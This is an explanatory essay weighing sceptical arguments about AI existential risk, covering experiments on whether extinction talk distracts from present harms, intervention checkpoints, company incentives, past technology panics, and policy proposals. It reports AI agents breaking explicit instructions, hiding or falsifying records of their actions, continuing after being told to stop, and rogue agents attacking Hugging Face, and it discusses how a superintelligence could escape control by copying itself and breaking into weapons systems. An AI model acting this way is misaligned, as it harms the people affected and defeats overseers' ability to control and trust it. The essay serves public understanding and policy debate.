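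If an inspection finds that the dam is weak, the first villager is wrong, but the other three may still be right. With AI, the four complaints concern how likely a disaster is, how severe it would be, how much of the public's attention it takes up, and which policies people use it to justify. Evidence for one complaint is seldom evidence for the others.

### Less likely, or less deadly?

Bloomberg's editors dispute how likely AI's dangers are in an October 2026 editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*. They argue that experts have reached no consensus on extinction, that newer models often do better than older ones on safety tests, and that flaws in engineering and oversight explain recent incidents with rogue agents better than mysterious new abilities do. They conclude that the evidence so far calls for "prudence more than panic".

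Experts have not agreed on whether AI is likely to cause extinction. The editorial also says that numerous technical analyses have found extinction threats "all but implausible", but RAND's, one of the few detailed studies, could not rule out extinction from a designed disease. The point about the incidents is better supported, though an engineering flaw can do a lot of damage.

A Breakthrough Journal article mainly disputes how severe AI's risks are. Its two writers, who claim no special knowledge of AI, think the risks are "catastrophic, not existential", and that people have paid too much attention to far-fetched routes to extinction and too little to plausible disasters in which humans misuse AI. They reject both the idea that AI agents are a threatening new form of life and the idea that these agents are overhyped office software. They also expect the remedies to be less novel and less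 sweeping than either side supposes.

Someone can accept all of this and still be very worried, since the Journal's writers call a nuclear war started with AI's help "unthinkable" even if it left survivors. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026), an economist and newspaper columnist, describes a new project in which AI systems forecast disasters. The systems put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. Those odds are much lower than the ones that made headlines in September, but if the true figure for 2050 were just under 5 per cent, the expected loss would still be nearly 50 million lives.

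### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The complaint that talk of extreme AI risks draws attention away from present ones is at least as old as the *Statement on AI Risk*. In June 2023 the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar complaint more recently, according to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*. When a listener at one of her talks objected that everyone already knew about nearer dangers such as chatbot addiction, she replied that she hardly ever heard them discussed: "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction."

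Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It helps companies turn the discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for those.
4. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions, false information and lost privacy.
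5. So talk of extinction is a distraction from present harms.

They find little support for the first three premises. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the fear and the investment in generative AI, which produces text and images. That investment grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what the third premise implies. The following year he signed SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risk, but also a law on companion chatbots, which deals with the sort of harm Tufekci had in mind.

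The fourth premise assumes that attention given to one danger is taken from another. However, someone who starts reading about AI because of one danger may go on to read about others. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew in 2023 while fear of extinction spread. But much of that evidence comes from one blogger's analysis, and one of the seven researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

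Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), ran a better test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they conducted three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

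The extinction headlines made people worry more about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But people did not consistently worry less about present harms. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those too. In the third, every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

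In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines did appear distracted from present harms, rating their impact 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing each at the usual 5 per cent level would produce three or four false alarms even if none of the effects were real. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no drop.

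This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not displace people's other worries, at least in the short term, but it is much weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, agendas and regulators' attention. A person can rate two dangers as serious on a questionnaire, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction has less time for other risks. Nobody seems to have properly tested whether the warnings draw institutions away from other risks, which would mean comparing budgets and time spent in hearings before and after the warnings spread.

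Surveys can also make the public seem more concerned about AI risk than it is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. But agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and the voters did not have to say what they would give up to make this risk a priority.

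Harford fears a different distraction, that AI draws attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and financial collapse. He thinks the most dangerous risks are those people have stopped watching. The experiments on AI's own harms do not address this concern, but the policies might, because Vermeer's recommendations for preventing AI from killing people were mostly about warheads, greenhouse gases and diseases.

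### Is the danger in people?

Many critics think the talk of superintelligence misplaces the blame. The roboticist Noel Sharkey put the risk down to "the natural stupidity of believing the hype", and one expert in the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) wrote that the most pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty:

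1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as carelessness, greed or malice.
2. People can therefore reduce the threat by correcting those failings.
3. They have good reasons to do so in any case.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence.

The record up to late 2026 mostly fits the first premise, since deliberate attacks have probably done more damage than stray AI agents. According to GZERO Media, Anthropic has disclosed that Iran used the company's AI to attack American ships and that China used it to monitor the Uyghur minority. In the Hugging Face case, too, OpenAI staff had seen warnings and let the tests continue.

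But people can find a human failing behind almost any accident if they trace the decisions back far enough. If an AI escaped control, for example, somebody would have been careless to build it. The first premise is then true of every technology, but it no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Deciding which failings matter requires studying how the machine could go wrong, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

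During the Second World War, American bomber pilots kept raising the wheels by mistake just after landing. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found that the levers for the wheels and the wing flaps looked the same and sat close together. He had a small rubber wheel fitted to the wheel lever and a wedge to the flap lever, and the mistakes practically stopped. Although the pilots had made the errors, someone had to examine the aircraft to find the remedy.

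Swoboda and colleagues accept that correcting ordinary human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI. This is a reason to spend money on training, supervision and law enforcement, but it does not show that studying more capable systems is a waste of money, unless there is too little for both.

### Chances to intervene

Other critics grant that a dangerous superintelligence is possible but point out that people would have to build it first. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and would turn the computers off. By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.

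In full, the argument is:

1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, several things would have to happen. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to shut it down.
2. Each of these is a checkpoint at which people could intervene.
3. So people can prevent the disaster by deciding well at any one of them.

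If people independently had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the danger at each of the five checkpoints, it would get past them all only about 3 per cent of the time, but if the chance were 10 per cent at each, it would get through 59 per cent of the time. The checkpoints are also unlikely to be independent, since a government that builds a superintelligence because it fears a rival will be tempted to give it weapons for the same reason. Philosophers have begun to use this kind of calculation. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) sorts the ways humanity could survive and derives rough estimates of p(doom) from them.

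Swoboda and colleagues think the last four checkpoints are of little use. They say a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, break into weapons systems, and leave copies of itself around the world. Some of this argument rests more on the definition of superintelligence than on evidence. If a superintelligence is by definition better than people at planning and persuasion, it will seem able to get around any obstacle, even ones like slow experiments that intelligence may not remove quickly.

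They have more hope for the first checkpoint, but it works only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause the most advanced work for six months, and none did. The evidence since then favours the sceptic more. Sam Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and the company later withheld a new model over safety concerns. So companies can stop when they see something go wrong. Schmidt's question has a less comforting answer, because the agents had been locked out of Hugging Face for a week before OpenAI realised they were its own.

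Checkpoints also take time to use, which is the main concern of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). Its more than 20 authors include Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Only a few thousand people now do research on the most advanced models, but if AI took over that work, copies of it might add the equivalent of millions more researchers.

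Suppose the next big advance in AI takes 12 months, and each advance halves the time needed for the one after it. Five advances then take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 months, a little under two years, instead of five years at a steady pace. The last takes about three weeks, less time than many governments need to arrange a hearing. But if ideas become harder to find, so that each advance takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, the same five take just over six years, and progress slows instead of speeding up. These numbers are invented, but they show that the outcome depends on how quickly research gets harder compared with how quickly the researchers improve.

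Chan and colleagues do not claim to know whether a radical acceleration will happen, and a summary of their paper by GovAI, the research centre where Chan works, calls the evidence for one preliminary. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek account, reports that the researchers think too few chips, tasks that are hard to automate, or diminishing returns from research could prevent it. Their best evidence is that Anthropic reported AI doing 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only general supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. That is a company's measurement of its own work, and the remaining 74 per cent may be much harder to automate. Even so, the figure is a reason not to assume that the checkpoints will come years apart.

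### Who profits from the warnings?

One of the most popular arguments is that AI companies have a financial motive to exaggerate the danger of their products, so people should discount what they say about it. Companies gain when people believe their products are powerful, and saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. The coming share sales make excitement especially valuable. GZERO Media adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both face bottlenecks in paying for and building data centres, which might make a general slowdown convenient for them.

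If the theory is that companies speed up to impress investors and slow down to save money, it fits whatever a company does, so a company's behavior can't confirm it.

Big Technology replies that pauses and regulation would hurt the companies far more than the publicity would help them. The September warnings led politicians to call for hearings and a halt to new data centres, just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations. The newsletter says this would be "a massive failure" as marketing. It grants that employees who speak out can benefit from podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but says this does not invalidate what they say. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. A company that wanted to advertise that it was dangerous would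 have had little reason to do that.

Warnings about AI deserve different weight depending on the pressures behind them. Anthropic told regulators in a filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies about to sell shares have a legal reason to list every possible danger, because investors may sue over one that was left out. The filing is therefore weak evidence of great danger, but it isn't advertising either. Hinton's warnings are harder to attribute to financial motives, since he left Google partly to speak freely.

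Some critics accept that the warnings are sincere. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on advanced AI to attending a service of someone else's religion, but calls the people there well-meaning experts rather than frauds. Ball is more concerned about who gets heard. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that journalists treat people inside the industry as authorities, whether they promise paradise or warn of doom, and leave outsiders a small box for sceptics. This is a reasonable complaint about whom journalists call, since knowing how to build a neural network does not make someone an expert on pandemics, armies or power grids.

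Opponents of regulation have interests too. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* observes that Peter Thiel, one of the first to warn that fear would lead to too much regulation of AI, has invested in several AI companies. A person's motive for making a claim is a reason to check it against evidence from people who don't share that motive, and such evidence often exists for AI. For example, AISI has measured what models can do in cyberattacks, so nobody has to rely on their makers' claims.

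### Panics and warnings of the past

Many inventions have prompted fears that now look silly. GZERO Media recalls fears about the printing press, about children kept awake by jazz on the radio and about television rotting the brain. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, because people might misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The argument is that most alarms about new technology prove exaggerated, so the alarm about AI probably is too.

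The conclusion depends on which alarms one counts. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and others warned American officials that adding lead to petrol would poison people. Companies kept adding it, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. The chairman of DuPont, which made the gases, reportedly called this "a science fiction tale". In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

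It is hard to tell whether some warnings were justified, even in hindsight. Before January 1, 2000, governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more repairing software that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Very little went wrong. The repairs may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. Countries that spent much less also had few failures, which suggests that some of the money was wasted.

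Even if most past alarms were false, that would not be enough reason to dismiss this one. If 19 in 20 had been false, a new one would still have a 1 in 20 chance of being right, which is very high for a danger that could kill millions. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, sums up the general rule that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

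The warnings that proved right described a chain of events in which other scientists could test each step. Molina and Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons were too stable to break down near the ground, so they would drift up to where strong sunlight would split them, and the chlorine this released would destroy ozone without being used up. People who worried about jazz on the radio gave no comparable account. Concern about AI-assisted hacking is now much closer to the ozone case, because testers have measured most of the steps. The warning that a superintelligence will kill everyone is further from it, because some of its steps involve machines that do not exist. Past panics are therefore a better reason to doubt the superintelligence warning than the hacking one.

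### What does "misaligned" mean?

The Breakthrough Journal argues that "misalignment" is incoherent because the word covers both obeying a harmful instruction and breaking a sensible one. It adds that even a rule as simple as not killing people lacks universal support, since armed forces are building autonomous weapons to kill. Without an agreed standard for what counts as misaligned, the term would be a poor basis for predicting disaster.

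Some definitions deserve this criticism. The 2025 survey of experts defined alignment for its participants as making AI systems "reliably pursue human values and interests", which leaves open whose values and which interests. But researchers can ask narrower questions, such as whether an agent did something its instructions forbade in a given run, hid or falsified a record of what it had done, or carried on after an authorised person told it to stop. People who disagree about politics and war can usually agree on the answers. If 30 runs in 10,000 break an explicit rule, a developer can try to lower that 0.3 per cent rate. Obeying a terrorist is a different fault, which researchers can count separately as a failure to refuse.

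With definitions like these, researchers can test the claim that agents sometimes act against instructions, and agents from several companies have been found to do so. The larger claim is harder to test. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but many doubted that anyone could define a useful red line for it. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the intelligence explosion that people fear.

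A company could, for instance, promise to stop if AI did half of its research. Anyone with access could check that figure, but it might pass 50 per cent without an intelligence explosion, or an explosion might start at 40 per cent. So the Journal is wrong that misalignment cannot be clearly defined, but partly right that the clear definitions do not capture what people fear most. If today's agents rarely broke rules, that would be encouraging, but it would not show how a much more capable system would behave.

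### The harm that precautions do

After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people. More than 2,000 people, most of them old, died from the strain of the evacuation and of living away from home. The government has attributed one death to radiation. Radiation would probably have harmed more people if nobody had left, but many specialists now think the authorities moved too many people and kept them away too long.

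Critics of drastic AI policy fear that people who believe extinction is near will accept measures they would otherwise refuse, and that the harm from those measures is more certain than the danger. New Humanist warns that "fear can harden law into tyranny" when democracies resort to emergency powers. A long halt to AI research could also delay new medicines, and people those medicines would have saved would die, though no one could identify them.

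Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a government can legitimately restrict people's freedom only if it gives them reasons they could accept, and that an expert's guess that the risk is 10 per cent is not such a reason. They suggest in effect that nobody would close an airport because two professors had predicted an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land. They first published the essay over two years ago and reposted it in autumn 2026 because they thought the estimates had become no more rigorous.

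Drastic policy might even increase the danger. *We’re all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations, revives the work of the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments can worsen threats to everyone's survival by treating them as matters of national security. Each state's survival depends on what the others do. If a state decides that superintelligence is so powerful that it must have it before its enemies do, it will speed up the race it fears.

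The usual answer is that a government can repeal a bad law, but nobody can undo an extinction. This is a strong reason to prefer reversible precautions and a weaker reason for permanent or secret ones, because emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. Critics also need to address the risk that governments that wait until a danger is proven may then have time only for drastic measures. The residents near Fukushima, for example, would have been better off if the plant's owner had built a higher sea wall.

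### What the two sides would do

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies tried to avoid both mistakes in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reported the next day that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Clark and Pachocki.

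Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary; they did not ask for a pause. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely could support this for the same reason that a town with few fires pays for a fire engine. A critic could reply that a government with the power to slow an industry may use it for other purposes, and that having emergency tools makes it easier to declare an emergency.

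Chan and colleagues go further. They want auditors inside AI companies and compulsory reports on how much research AI does, how fast it is advancing and how far AI takes part in important research decisions. They also propose limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and the power to stop dangerous experiments. Their concerns extend beyond extinction to pandemics and cyberattacks that arrive faster than society can adapt, research that escapes human supervision, and a small lead in AI that gives one company or state decisive power over the rest.

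In a strategy paper summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND takes a middle course. Because nobody knows how the next stage will go, it advises the United States to keep its options open by funding safety research, better knowledge of who has how much computing power, ways to verify future agreements, and emergency plans now. An open letter described in the AI Safety Newsletter and signed by more than 50,000 people goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

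The sceptics themselves propose many of these measures. Bloomberg's editors want Congress to require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and incidents in confidence. They also want it to clarify who is liable when a model harms outsiders, and to fund government testing, alignment research and stronger defences for critical infrastructure. GZERO Media wants an independent international body that would do for AI what central banks do for finance.

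| Measure | Who tends to support it | What one has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger defences against cyberattacks and epidemics | Both sides | That such attacks happen, with or without AI |
| Outside testing of the most capable models | Both sides | That models can do serious harm, and that developers may miss it |
| Reports of incidents and dangerous capabilities | Both sides | That regulators cannot act on what they don't know |
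| Liability for harm to outsiders | Many on both sides | That companies take more care when they have to pay |
| Research on why models break rules | Both sides | That this behaviour could matter outside tests |
| Tools for slowing down, kept in reserve | Mainly the worried | That progress might outrun governments |
| Binding limits on the pace of progress | The more worried | That it probably will, and soon |
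| A ban on superintelligence | The most worried | That someone could build one and nobody could control it |

People can support the first five measures without any view on extinction. A campaigner who insists that everyone first accept a 10 per cent chance of doom may needlessly lose allies, and a sceptic who disputes that estimate has not given a reason to oppose outside testing. Narayanan and Kapoor want a "big tent" safety movement partly because they think a focus on extinction drives such allies away.

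The last two measures would cost a great deal and would be hard to justify by the risk of fraud, hacking or even a plausible pandemic, for which there are cheaper remedies. The case for them depends instead on how likely it is that AI will soon improve itself faster than people can follow. The reports that Chan and colleagues want, on how much research AI does and how fast it is advancing, would provide some of the missing evidence, and a government could require them without first deciding who is right.
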